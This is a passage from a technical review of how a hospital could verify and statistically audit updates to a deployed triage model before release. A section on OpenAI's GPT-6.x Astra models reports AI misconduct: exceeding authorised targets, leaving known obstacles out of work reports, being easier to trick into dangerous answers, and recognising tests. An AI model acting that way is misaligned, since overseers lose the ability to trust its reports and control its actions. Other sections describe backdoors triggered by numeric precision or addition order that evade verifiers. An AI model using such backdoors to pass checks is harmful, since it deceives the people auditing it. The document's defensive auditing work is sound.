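On Split-CIFAR10, a similar test with photographs, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task and then changed only its final part, which the main text describes as a single linear layer and the appendix describes as a small network. The new method was more accurate than the others at telling animals from vehicles, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than what the others achieved in practice, as is normal for a worst-case bound. Learning to identify all the classes remained very hard for every method.

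The language tests used five or so commercial and open embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left these models unchanged and trained only a linear layer on their output. For hate speech, they trained the layer on one dataset, certified a region for it and then updated it on five others. For sentiment, they began with English reviews and moved on to other languages. Most updates kept useful accuracy on the new data, and the certificates guaranteed a meaningful level of accuracy on the original task.

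These results provide little evidence about updating the language models themselves. Interval bound propagation gives exact ranges for a single linear layer with a fixed input, so the problem of depth doesn't arise. The certificate would not cover a LoRA update that changes layers inside the model. The hate speech comparison is also uneven, because the baseline was M2-BERT, a single embedding model trained with a standard method against forgetting. A different embedding model that beat it may simply have been a better model.

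The approach could still suit a hospital whose supplier agrees to change only the last layer. The hospital would use a hash to check the other layers and would check that each weight in the last layer is within its interval. With 3,072 inputs and five urgency levels, that layer has 15,360 weights. If the supplier wanted to keep those weights secret, range proofs would take about 10 seconds at the speed Lycklama and colleagues reported for federated learning.

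### Comparing two finished networks

A certified region covers many models on a sample of cases. Differential verification compares only two models, the current one and the candidate, but it bounds how much their outputs differ for every input in a chosen range.

A simple way to do this is to bound each model separately and subtract. Suppose the incumbent multiplies its input by 2, the candidate multiplies it by 2.1, and the input lies between 0 and 1. The outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 2.1, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere from −2.1 to 2. The actual difference is $-0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0. Differential verification gets this tighter answer by following the difference from layer to layer:

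$$w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2 = w_1 (x_1 - x_2) + (w_1 - w_2)\, x_2.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights of this layer.

ReluDiff introduced this approach in 2020. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved it with the tool VeryDiff, which uses zonotopes. Zonotopes record how values depend on shared inputs and so avoid mistakes like the one with $h - h$. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that the method gives a difference of exactly zero for two identical networks, while bounding each network separately would leave a gap.

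VeryDiff proved that the outputs of two networks stay within a fixed distance of each other in 150 aircraft collision-avoidance problems and 352 digit-recognition problems. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved this in 121 and 175, respectively. But α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples in the digit-recognition problems, so it might be useful to run both.

Proving that two classifiers always make the same decision is harder, and tracking the difference between them didn't help. Two classifiers also usually don't agree across a wide range of inputs, because an update is meant to change some decisions. Teuber and colleagues propose the weaker requirement that the candidate agree with the incumbent wherever the incumbent's confidence is at least some level $c$. At that confidence, the incumbent's top answer leads every other answer by at least $\ln(c/(1-c))$, or about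 2.2 for 90%. The proof must then show that the difference between the models can't overturn such a lead. In tests on networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

This would let the hospital require an update to preserve the current model's confident decisions, including its confident mistakes. If the current model confidently misses certain strokes, the check rejects a candidate that catches them. The method has so far been tested on fairly small networks with numerical inputs, and its advantage may shrink when the two models' weights differ more. A proof can cover the natural ranges of vital signs, but it is much less clear what range of nurse's notes it should cover.

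### Repairing or writing weights to a specification

Provable repair calculates an update from the requirement. Suppose the neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ should give at least 0.5 for the input $(1, 3)$, where it now gives −1. Adding 0.375 to both weights makes that output exactly 0.5 and keeps the output for $(1, 1)$ positive, at 1.75. No repair that changes each weight by less than 0.375 would work. For a single layer, each such requirement is a linear inequality in the weights, so standard software can find the smallest repair or show that none exists.

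Sotoudeh and Thakur extended this idea to deep networks in 2021. Changing an early layer can switch later neurons on or off, so they separated the part of the calculation that decides which neurons are active from the part that produces the output. A repair guarantees the required behaviour for the listed cases or input regions, but the hospital would still have to test whether the repair made other patients' results worse.

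In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) set a small network's weights without training it. A language model turns a plain-language rule into a program that sets the weights, and the researchers then try to prove that the network follows the rule for every input in a stated range. They certified 12 of 15 networks, including one that checks all $10^{16}$ possible 16-digit card numbers. One of the 12 initially gave the wrong weekday for every date because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5. The proof succeeded after they corrected the constant.

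Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced networks that passed as exact on the first attempt for 25 of 30 new rules. The other five networks calculated taxes and were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar amount tested. An open model with 27 billion weights passed 23 of the 30 under the same conditions, or 25 when it had more time and could run its code.

The experiment most relevant to updates changed one weight at a time. Of 567 changes that made a network wrong, random tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 (7.4%), while the proofs caught all 567. But such proofs need an exact rule, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a wrong rule is certified just as readily. A hospital could write an exact rule for flagging low blood pressure, though ordinary code would do that more simply, but it couldn't write one for the whole judgement of a triage nurse.

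### Proofs and rounding on real hardware

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may be proving facts about a different network from the one deployed.

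Some backdoors respond to the machine running the network instead of to the input. One adds 1 to $2^{24}$ and then subtracts $2^{24}$, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This result determines whether the network behaves normally. A digit classifier with this backdoor was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers tested missed the backdoor when the network ran at a different precision from the verifier.

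Other backdoors are triggered by the order in which numbers are added. One classifier worked normally when a GPU processed ten images at once but failed when it processed one at a time. Every verifier caught that backdoor. They all missed a subtler version, but none of the eight computing set-ups in the study triggered it. Several verifiers missed a version of intermediate difficulty, and one set-up did trigger it, so addition order is a real threat, though it has been demonstrated less thoroughly than the threat from precision.

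The risk of a false certificate depends heavily on who chose the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that certifies an image when it proves that small changes to the image can't alter the network's answer. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found no false certificates for test images at the usual size of change. He then added a million to every neuron in one layer and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. The digit classifier's accuracy barely moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images had false certificates. Two other networks had at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

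A narrow box around an honestly trained incumbent probably leaves little room for this kind of sabotage, because it rules out such enormous changes. Differential verification lacks this protection if a dishonest supplier wrote the candidate's weights.

Verifiers can account for rounding in several ways. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed model. Verde's reproducible operators, which fix the order of every addition, could make this practical. Murray calculates how far rounding can move the output and requires the proof to leave at least that much margin. His certifier rejected every false certificate he had found and took milliseconds per image. It covers only fairly simple networks, and the program itself isn't formally verified, although the theory behind it is.

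Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid rounding in most of their networks. The weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, and the sums stay small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to represent every intermediate result exactly, whatever order the terms are added in. This fails in the faster 16-bit formats. In one of them, a network that measures distances in a maze started to make errors at step 684.

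Verifying the program code itself is the most direct approach, but it isn't yet practical. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another tool, CBMC, solved 371 but got 121 wrong.

For now, the hospital should run the candidate with the same number format, software and batch size that the proof assumes, and check how much rounding error the proof leaves room for. A lower end of 0.6, as in the first example, leaves plenty of room in 32-bit arithmetic for a network without extreme weights. If the lower end is barely above zero, the proof may not hold on a different graphics card, because rounding can differ between cards.

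## Statistical tests against the model in service

When the hospital has no exact rule to prove, it can run both models on the same patients and compare their scores. It divides the patients into slices, which are groups defined in advance, such as patients with suspected strokes or children under five. For each slice $s$, let $D_s$ be the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's, so a negative $D_s$ means the candidate is worse. The hospital can only estimate $D_s$, using the average difference $\hat D_s$ over the patients in its test. It also sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest drop in expected score it will accept in any slice.

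### Three release rules

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian) distinguishes three rules that are easy to confuse. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of $\hat D$, the typical size of its sampling error, and let $z = 1.645$, the usual multiplier for a 5% error rate.

| Rule | Release if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$ | The measured loss is within the tolerance |
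| No detected harm | $\hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ | The data don't show that the true loss exceeds the tolerance |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ | The data show that the true loss is within the tolerance |

Suppose the candidate's true score is 0.20 lower than the incumbent's, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. If sampling errors are normally distributed, the point-estimate rule releases this candidate about 7% of the time, the no-detected-harm rule about 56% and the non-inferiority rule about 0.08%.

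A smaller test has a larger standard error, which makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. A supplier that reports "no significant regression" is using the no-detected-harm rule and could have got the same result by testing very few patients.

### Many slices and one candidate

Each test is another chance of a false alarm, so analysts who run many tests at once often divide the permitted error by the number of tests. Under the no-detected-harm rule, this correction makes harm harder to detect in every slice, so a bad candidate passes more easily as the number of slices grows.

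Zhang and colleagues simulated this 20,000 times with 512 examples per slice and a tolerance of 0.02. The candidate gained 0.08 in every slice but one, where it lost 0.022. That loss exceeded the tolerance, so every release was an error.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority (exact test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

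The researchers could calculate the test's error probability exactly because each simulated score difference was either 0.2 or −0.2. The candidate was only 0.002 beyond the tolerance, so releasing it once would do little damage. But the no-detected-harm rule also often misses larger losses. With 32 slices and the same settings, it would release about half of the candidates that lost 0.046 in one slice, more than twice the tolerance.

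The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of slices, and the proof is short. Suppose a candidate is beyond the tolerance in at least one slice, and call that slice $s^*$. The hospital releases the candidate only if it passes in every slice, so it must pass in $s^*$ too. If each slice's test has error probability $\alpha$, then

$$\Pr[\text{release}] \le \Pr[\text{pass in } s^*] \le \alpha.$$

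Adding slices only adds tests that the candidate must pass. The argument holds even if results in different slices are correlated, but the supplier must freeze the candidate before anyone looks at its results on the test cases.

Extra slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass. In the same simulation, a candidate that gained 0.01 in every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice instead of 512, it passed almost every time.

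The 5% limit applies to how often a bad candidate passes. The share of released candidates that are bad can be much higher if most of the supplier's updates are bad. Suppose the test uses 32 slices of 512 examples, and that 95 of 100 candidates are as bad as the simulated bad one and five are as good as the simulated safe one. The test would release about 2.5 bad candidates and 1.2 good ones, so about two-thirds of the released models would be harmful.

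### Many candidates and one set of test cases

A supplier may have 100 versions of the update and want to release any that passes, which raises the same problem as retries. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 bad candidates with 2,048 examples each. Testing each one at the 5% level and accepting any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

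Two methods avoid such a strict level for each candidate. The supplier can search freely on separate development data and submit only its favourite. Alternatively, it can fix the order of the candidates in advance, and the hospital tests them in that order at the full 5% level until one fails. The hospital can then approve a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

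The simulated candidates had independent results. Versions of one model usually resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together, so searching among them would probably inflate the error less than in the simulation. The correction is still valid, though it may be stricter than necessary.

### Falling back to the incumbent

If the changed model fails the test, the model in service stays in place. The model in service needs no test of its own because its difference from itself is zero by definition. A model that samples its text can give different answers when the same weights are run twice, so the hospital should save the outputs of the model in service and reuse them in the comparison.

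A candidate that fails the test is rejected, and a repaired version needs new test cases unless the hospital planned in advance for repeated testing. If the hospital retested repaired versions on the same patients, the supplier could keep adjusting the model until it happened to pass.

This design comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from rewards. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement, which chooses a new policy using part of the data collected under an existing policy and tests it on the rest. It returns the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a level set by the user. Thomas and other colleagues later extended the approach to a broader class, called Seldonian algorithms. Users specify which behaviour is unacceptable and how often they will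 tolerate it, and the algorithm may return no solution. Zhang and colleagues adapt this by comparing every candidate with the incumbent and returning the incumbent when a Seldonian algorithm would return no solution.

Keeping the model in service is safe only compared with switching to the candidate. If a new illness has made a hospital's triage model unreliable, rejecting an update leaves that model in use, and the hospital may need to send more decisions to a nurse.

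### The number of cases

Non-inferiority tests can need a lot of data. With Hoeffding's bound, a sufficient number of examples in each slice is

$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Here $W$ is the width of the range of possible score differences, $K$ is the number of slices, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good candidate. The margin $\gamma = D + \varepsilon$ is the distance between the true change and the largest acceptable loss.

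Suppose the candidate is exactly as accurate as the incumbent in each of eight slices and the tolerance is 2 points, so $\gamma = 0.02$. A score difference can run from −1 to 1, so $W = 2$. For a 5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing,

$$n \ge 5{,}000 \times (1.731 + 2.093)^2 \approx 73{,}000.$$

The hospital would need about 585,000 labelled patients in total, which is unrealistic for most hospitals.

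Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits. They treated each digit as a slice, set a tolerance of 0.03 and proposed blends of the old and new weights. The procedure returned the incumbent in all ten runs, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The samples were too small for any candidate to pass. With 35 to 37 test images per digit, Hoeffding's margin was about 0.41, so a candidate had to beat the incumbent by about 38 percentage points. Even a perfect candidate couldn't do that against a model that was already about 95% accurate. The runs show that the fallback works, but not that the test can approve a useful update.

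Much of this requirement arises because Hoeffding's bound must hold however much the differences vary within their range. Two versions of one model usually agree on most patients, so most of the differences are zero. If they disagree on 2% of patients, the empirical Bernstein bound would need roughly 3,000 patients per slice instead of 73,000. A hospital planning such a test should first measure how often the models disagree, because this requires no labels.

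### DISCERN and labels for disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a whole procedure, DISCERN, on this fact. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between them. If they disagree on a share $\rho$ of cases and each answer scores 1 or 0, then

$$|D| \le \rho.$$

The model in service and the candidate both run on incoming cases, and the software counts how often they disagree. If it can show that the disagreement rate $\rho$ is below the tolerance, it approves the candidate without anyone labelling a case. For example, two models that disagree on 0.5% of patients can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points.

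If the models disagree more often, a clinician labels a random selection of the disagreements. If the software picks each disagreement with probability $\pi = 1/4$, it counts each labelled case four times to make up for the unlabelled ones, and counts every agreement as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of $D$. DISCERN uses an anytime-valid bound, so the hospital can check the result every day and stop as soon as it is clear. The software approves the candidate when the bound rules out a loss as large as the tolerance, and raises an alarm when the bound rules out a gain or no change.

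Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows roughly as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ if clinicians label cases without knowing where the models disagree. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a 5% disagreement rate ($\rho = 0.05$) cuts the labelling by a factor of 20, and no other valid method could do much better. However, the hospital has to run both models on every case in the audit.

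He tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of classifiers and on 70 fine-tuned versions of small language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates finished without any labels. Among those with more than 1% disagreement, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling all cases. In the main set of tests, DISCERN raised an alarm on 98.6% of updates that lost at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 chances. It caught about 92% of such updates to the language models.

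The zero-label result depends heavily on the kind of update. Most of the harmless updates were minor, such as storing weights with fewer digits or retraining the last layer with a new random seed, and the typical disagreement rate was at most 0.3%. But fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31% of cases. In the medical, legal and policy updates described earlier, 19% to 41% of decisions changed even outside the intended areas. At those rates, zero-label approval is impossible, and the theoretical saving falls to a factor of two to five.

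An overall approval can also hide harm to a small group. If 1% of patients have strokes and the models disagree on 0.8% of all patients, they could disagree on four-fifths of the stroke patients. DISCERN can test subgroups separately, and the hospital should do this for any group it needs to protect.

Whether a case gets labeled must not depend on its correct answer. If clinicians label a disagreement because a patient came to harm, the sample contains too many failures and DISCERN's guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also doesn't cover open-ended chat, where a judge rates the quality of each answer. Two chat models rarely produce identical text, so almost every case would count as a disagreement anyway.

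### A limit on every answer

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, apply a check each time the model runs. The incumbent's weights stay as they are, and a learned component proposes changes to the numbers that pass between its layers. A separate checker calculates the worst effect these changes could have on the output. If $p_c$ is the probability that the incumbent gives to answer $c$, and $p'_c$ is the probability after the changes, the checker requires

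$$p'_c \ge e^{-H} p_c \quad \text{for every answer } c.$$

If the system can't confirm this, or if the total possible damage across the request's items is too large, it returns the incumbent's output for the whole request. The check needs correct bounds on the remaining layers and sound arithmetic, but it doesn't need labels or assume that the proposed changes are good.

With $H = 0.1$, an answer with a probability of 60% must keep at least 54%, so it stays in first place. Close decisions can still change, because an answer at 52% may fall to 47% and lose its lead. The limit also preserves the incumbent's confident mistakes, because a wrong answer at 99% can't fall below about 90%.

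This leaves little room for improvement. In an audit on a dataset of linked research papers, the method raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of about 0.65% in relative terms. The researchers were 95% confident that fewer than 0.95% of requests got worse by more than a small tolerance, and that at most 0.51% of individual predictions changed from right to wrong. A simpler method that adjusted only the final output, under the same limit, achieved 86% of the gain and ran faster. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez worked mainly with graph neural networks, which process linked items such as papers and their citations, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the hospital's language model.

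### Faults that the tests miss

These tests can detect a decline only in what the hospital measures. If the score covers the urgency level but not the written explanation, the explanations can get worse without affecting the result. If nobody defined a slice for patients whose notes include a second language, a candidate could misjudge many of those patients and still pass.

An average can also stay the same within a slice while individual decisions change. If an update introduces errors for 20 stroke patients and corrects errors for another 20, the average does not change. Detecting this requires testing the changed decisions, for example by measuring leakage, the share of decisions that change outside the update's declared scope. A candidate can also pass while being slightly worse in every slice, and these small losses can add up over many updates.

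The test cases must represent the patients the model will be used on next. Balachandran simulated changing traffic and compared DISCERN's running estimate with a moving average of the true difference. The estimate's 95% bounds missed that average at some point in 6.4% of trials with gradual change and 15.9% of trials with sudden bursts. When the calculation was restarted every 2,000 cases, the bounds missed it in 0.01% of these shorter periods with gradual change and 6.5% with sudden bursts. No calculation on past cases can detect a change that happens after release.

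Backdoors with rare triggers remain the hardest case. If a dishonest supplier adds one to a copy of the model in service, the two models agree on every patient whose data lacks the trigger, so DISCERN would approve the copy quickly and without labels.

### Release decisions at OpenAI

Large AI companies also compare a new model with the previous one. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse in two unnamed safety evaluations. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety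 concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

None of these accounts gives an error rate, a sample size or a passing threshold, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI requires evidence that a new model is no worse, or blocks a model only when a test happens to catch a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. Reviewers can weigh evidence that a formula would miss, but outsiders can't calculate how often they would approve a worse model.

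OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A 0% result is stronger evidence the more trials it comes from. With no failures in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With no failures in 10,000, the limit would be 0.03%.

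Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had given poor reporting to users as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1. A non-inferiority rule with no tolerance for worse reporting would have rejected GPT-6.2 too. OpenAI may have judged the decline small enough to accept. If it had published a tolerance before the tests, outsiders could have checked that judgement.

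The company also adjusted when GPT-6.2 refuses dangerous requests, after tests showed that it had become easier to trick into answering them. Under Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the adjusted model would count as a new candidate and need fresh test prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores overstate how well it will behave in service, and running more of the same tests doesn't correct the error.

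Outside reviewers may help choose the tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, one of the four, will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps.

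## Changes confined to a scope declared in advance

The supplier describes its candidate as better with chest pain, which implies that decisions about other patients stay as they were. A test of average scores can't confirm this. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir propose that the supplier declare, before training, where the update will act. They call this region a declared change envelope, or scope. The audit then has four steps:

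1. The supplier writes a rule that places every possible input inside or outside the scope, such as "the nurse recorded chest pain as the main complaint".
2. It publishes a hash of the rule and then trains the candidate.
3. The hospital runs both models on the same incoming patients and uses the rule to set aside those inside the scope.
4. Among the remaining patients, it counts how often the two models choose different urgency levels. It accepts the candidate if it can show that this rate is below an agreed tolerance.

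The audit needs no labels because it compares the models with each other, not with correct answers. It therefore penalizes an update as much for correcting a mistake outside the scope as for introducing one there.

### Fixing the scope before training

If the supplier could choose the scope after training, it could list exactly the inputs whose decisions had changed, and no changes would fall outside it. The hash only prevents the supplier from redrawing the scope after publishing the hash. The supplier could still declare a scope of "all patients", which would pass every audit. A dishonest supplier could also train first and then publish a scope that matches the changed decisions, or publish ten hashes and later reveal the most convenient rule. If the hospital provides the training records, it can insist on receiving a single hash before it hands them over. It should also read the rule,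 since one fitted to the results would probably look odd or cover a large share of patients.

The hash should also cover the tolerance. Usama and Qadir left the tolerance out of their hash, so they had to divide the permitted error in one of their tests by 16 to account for four candidates and four possible tolerances.

If the rule is in ordinary language, a judge has to decide which inputs it covers. In the study, the judge was a language model, and it recognised only 63–77% of the inputs that belonged in the scope. Missing such an input makes the audit stricter, because an intended change then counts as leakage. Wrongly placing an input inside the scope hides leakage, so a person should check a sample of the inputs the judge placed there.

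The hospital could also keep both models and use the rule to send only in-scope patients to the candidate. No decision outside the scope could then change. Usama and Qadir found that this lost 10–25% of the intended change because the judge missed some in-scope inputs. A rule based on a recorded field, such as the main complaint, should lose less, and this may be the simplest safe arrangement for a narrow update.

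### Scope mass, leakage and containment

Let $E$ be the scope and $x$ a random input from the hospital's traffic. Three quantities describe an update:

- Scope mass, $m = \Pr[x \in E]$, is the share of inputs inside the scope.
- Leakage, $\lambda = \Pr[\text{decision changes} \mid x \notin E]$, is the share of decisions outside the scope that change.
- Containment, $\kappa = \Pr[x \in E \mid \text{decision changes}]$, is the share of changed decisions that lie inside the scope.

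If a share $c$ of the decisions inside the scope change, the share of all decisions that change is

$$\phi = mc + (1-m)\lambda.$$

One update in the experiments had a scope mass of 8.9% and changed 23.7% of the decisions inside it, so the first term alone is $0.089 \times 0.237 \approx 2.1\%$. Even with no leakage, this update would have failed a 2% limit on total change. DISCERN's approval without labels has the same limitation because it depends on total disagreement. The update's actual leakage was 21.8%, so the total change was about 22% and the containment was just under 10%.

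Usama and Qadir add that a total limit loose enough to admit such an update would give little assurance about inputs outside the scope, but this is too strong for a small scope. A 5% limit on total change would leave room for the intended 2.1% and still cap leakage at $5\%/0.911 \approx 5.5\%$. The problem grows with the size of the intended change. Suppose chest-pain patients make up 20% of the hospital's traffic and the update is meant to change 30% of the decisions about them. This accounts for 6% of all decisions, so the hospital might set a total limit of 8%. A candidate that changed no chest-pain decisions could then change 10% of the others and still pass.

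### A bound for an audit that can stop at any time

If the hospital wants to stop the audit as soon as it has enough evidence, it needs an anytime-valid bound, which holds however often the hospital checks the results. Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who instead recalculated an ordinary bound after every five inputs and stopped as soon as the update passed. The auditor approved 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit, although the bound's nominal error rate was 5%.

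An anytime-valid bound works like a series of bets. Someone who doubts that the leakage is $p$ starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each input at odds that would be fair if it were $p$. After $t$ inputs, of which $S$ had changed decisions, the stake is

$$M_t(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^{S}(1-q)^{t-S}\,dq}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}.$$

The numerator averages over every possible leakage rate $q$ because the doubter doesn't know the true one. If the true rate is $p$, the expected stake stays at 1 however long the betting continues. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every patient and rule out a leakage rate of $p$ the first time it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error.

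Suppose the hospital wants to rule out leakage of 5% or more and sees no changed decisions. The integral is then $1/(t+1)$, so the condition is

$$\frac{1}{(t+1)\,0.95^{t}} \ge 20,$$

which first holds at $t = 158$. A test with a fixed sample size needs only $0.95^{n} \le 0.05$, or 59 inputs. Most of the difference comes from leaving the tolerance open, since the same calculation gives a valid bound for every tolerance at once. The researchers also describe a test for a single tolerance declared in advance. With the settings they chose, it would need 68 inputs here and would still allow the hospital to stop at any time.

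The audit needs many more inputs if some of the change leaks outside the scope. If 3% of decisions there change, the open-tolerance bound needs about 1,500 inputs to rule out a rate of 5%. As with Hoeffding's bound, the inputs must be a random sample that played no part in training or choosing the candidate.

### A model's disagreement with itself

The count would be misleading if the incumbent's own decisions varied between runs. They can vary because software processes inputs in batches, and rounding can differ between batches. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with different batches, 0.71% of decisions changed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across six models, the figure ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%. In nearly all of these decisions, two answers had almost the same score.

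An audit can't attribute a change to the update if the change is smaller than the incumbent's disagreement with itself, so the hospital should measure that disagreement before it agrees on a tolerance. A tolerance well below 1% is realistic only with software that fixes the order of additions, such as Verde's reproducible operators.

### How far ordinary updates spread

The main test used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using LoRA, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and methods for editing single facts. A medical update and a legal update each used 2,000 questions from the field. A third, the policy update, taught the model to file science and technology news under business. These are the results of the first LoRA run for each:

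| Model and update | Scope mass | Decisions changed inside the scope | Leakage | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama 8B, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

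Across all runs of these updates, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope. Larger models still had this problem. At 72 billion weights, the medical update leaked about 7% and the policy update 14–15%.

Accuracy figures would have hidden much of this. The Qwen medical update raised accuracy outside its scope by 1.1 points, so it could easily pass a non-inferiority test there. Yet about 4.4% of the decisions outside its scope changed from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

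Some updates leaked because the model learned the wrong rule from them. In the news data, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C. After the policy update, more than 80% of the changed decisions outside the scope had moved to C, whatever the question. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama. Another update trained Qwen on 400 deliberately false facts, so the training answer always differed from the model's own best answer. The model learned to avoid its best answer everywhere, and its accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

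The topic of an update is a poor predictor of where it will leak. A language model's judgement of which inputs were in scope predicted which decisions outside the scope would change about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, how close the incumbent model's decision was on an input predicted these changes much better. A short trial run of the update also predicted them well in most cases. But even with these forecasts, a supplier would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic as in scope to keep leakage down to 5%.

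These were mostly exam-style questions in a single format. The table gives a hospital reason to measure leakage in its own triage model, but it isn't an estimate for that model, because the hospital's figures could be higher or lower.

### KL divergence and anchoring

Leakage closely followed one measurable quantity, the KL divergence between the two models' answers outside the scope. If the incumbent gives answer $y$ the probability $p_0(y)$ and the candidate gives it $p_1(y)$, the divergence is

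$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y) \ln \frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Across the 256 variants, the rank correlation between leakage and the average divergence was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the variants have the same order on both measures.

Usama and Qadir prove that the decision on an input can change only if the divergence on that input is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap between the probabilities of the incumbent's top two answers. If the incumbent gives "urgent" 60% and "routine" 30%, then $g = 0.3$ and the divergence must reach at least 0.045. The proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting upper bound on leakage is tight, but in the experiments it was never more than 4.6 times the observed leakage. A supplier can calculate the bound on its own unlabelled data before submitting a candidate.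 Of 99 variants with a calculated bound below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5%.

Common ways to restrain an update did little to reduce this divergence. At its stronger setting, a penalty on the size of the weight change, the training counterpart of a norm limit, left leakage at 7–20%. Applying only a quarter of the update reduced leakage to 4–8% but also cut the policy update's intended effect from about 83 points to 36 for Qwen and 45 for Llama.

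Anchoring worked better. During training, the supplier also runs the incumbent on a set $A$ of unlabelled inputs and penalises the candidate for departing from the incumbent's probabilities:

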